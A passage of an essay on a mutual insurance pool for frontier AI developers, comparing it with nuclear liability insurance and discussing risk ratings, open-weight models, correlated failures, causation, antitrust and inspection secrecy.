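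The total saving is $50 million in every row, and the rule only determines how the ten developers divide it. Friedman suggests rating by size, with a formula based on measures such as computing power, number of parameters and revenue. These measures are easy to check, but the formula would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one of the same size. T would save less than the tests cost, so it would not run them.

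Making the developer at fault pay first gives T enough reason to test and leaves the other developers some reason to watch it. But if T had only $300 million, testing would save it just $15 million, less than the tests cost, so it would skip them, like any judgment-proof firm. The pool would compensate the victims in full, but T would be as dangerous as before unless the other developers intervened.

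A risk rating works only if someone can tell that T is six times as dangerous as its competitors. American car insurers fund an institute that rates the safety of cars. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the institute rates cars honestly because insurers lose money if the ratings are wrong. But insurers soon notice a bad rating because car crashes are common. AI catastrophes would be too rare to reveal bad ratings this way, so the pool would have to rely on tests and inspections.

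There is some evidence that insurance can reduce rare, severe accidents. Trout cites studies in which insurance appears to have reduced serious pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. Its effect on small, frequent pollution was weak at best and sometimes harmful.

### Where AI differs from nuclear power

The American nuclear industry has 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites, according to Legis1, while a pool for frontier AI might have ten members. Raising the same $15 billion would require $1.5 billion from each developer, more than nine times the charge for a reactor. Ten companies can watch one another more easily than the owners of 54 sites can, but if one cannot pay, each of the others owes 11% more.

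Nobody can run an American reactor without a licence, so a company cannot avoid the scheme by refusing to join. An AI developer, however, could stay outside a pool by training its models abroad or keeping below the legal threshold. If charges made the members' products expensive, customers might move to developers that no one inspects. As with liability, a law that applied wherever a developer sold its models would reduce this problem.

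Open-weight models are harder for a pool to insure. A reactor's owner can shut it down after a bad inspection, but a developer can't recall weights it has published. The pool would have to inspect such a model before release, and might have to charge premiums for it for years afterwards. Revenue would also be a poor measure of the risk, because a developer can give a model away to millions of people and earn nothing from it.

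Insurance works best when accidents happen independently. But one fault in a popular base model could injure people in thousands of places at once, and developers that trained on the same bad data might all have the same fault. A catastrophe could also reduce every developer's income when the charge was due. Price–Anderson's annual limit on payments eases a similar burden on reactor owners by making victims wait longer for compensation.

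It may also be hard to prove that a model caused the harm. Reddy points out that the causal chain from a reactor failure to the resulting injuries is clear, whereas an AI model might contribute to a biological attack through several intermediate steps. If a pool pays only after a court has found a developer liable, it might rarely have to pay, and its members would then have little reason to police one another.

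Competition law is more of an obstacle for AI developers, which compete directly, than it was for power companies in 1979, most of which had regional monopolies. Friedman thinks that genuine safety agreements would probably be legal but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. Exempting shared tests and inspections while still banning agreements on prices would be fairly easy. Agreements to delay a new model would be more difficult, since a delay could protect the public and also help whichever developer was furthest behind.

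Inspections could also expose trade secrets. The nuclear institute has borrowed staff from the companies it inspects, and Trout suggests that AI developers could similarly lend engineers to a mutual. But an engineer on loan from one developer could learn how a competitor trains its models. A developers' pool could instead hire its own inspectors, just as American Nuclear Insurers, which sells liability insurance to reactor sites, has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff. The pool could then share only each member's rating with the others. Members would know less about their competitors' failings, so most of the pressure to fix them would have to come from the pool.
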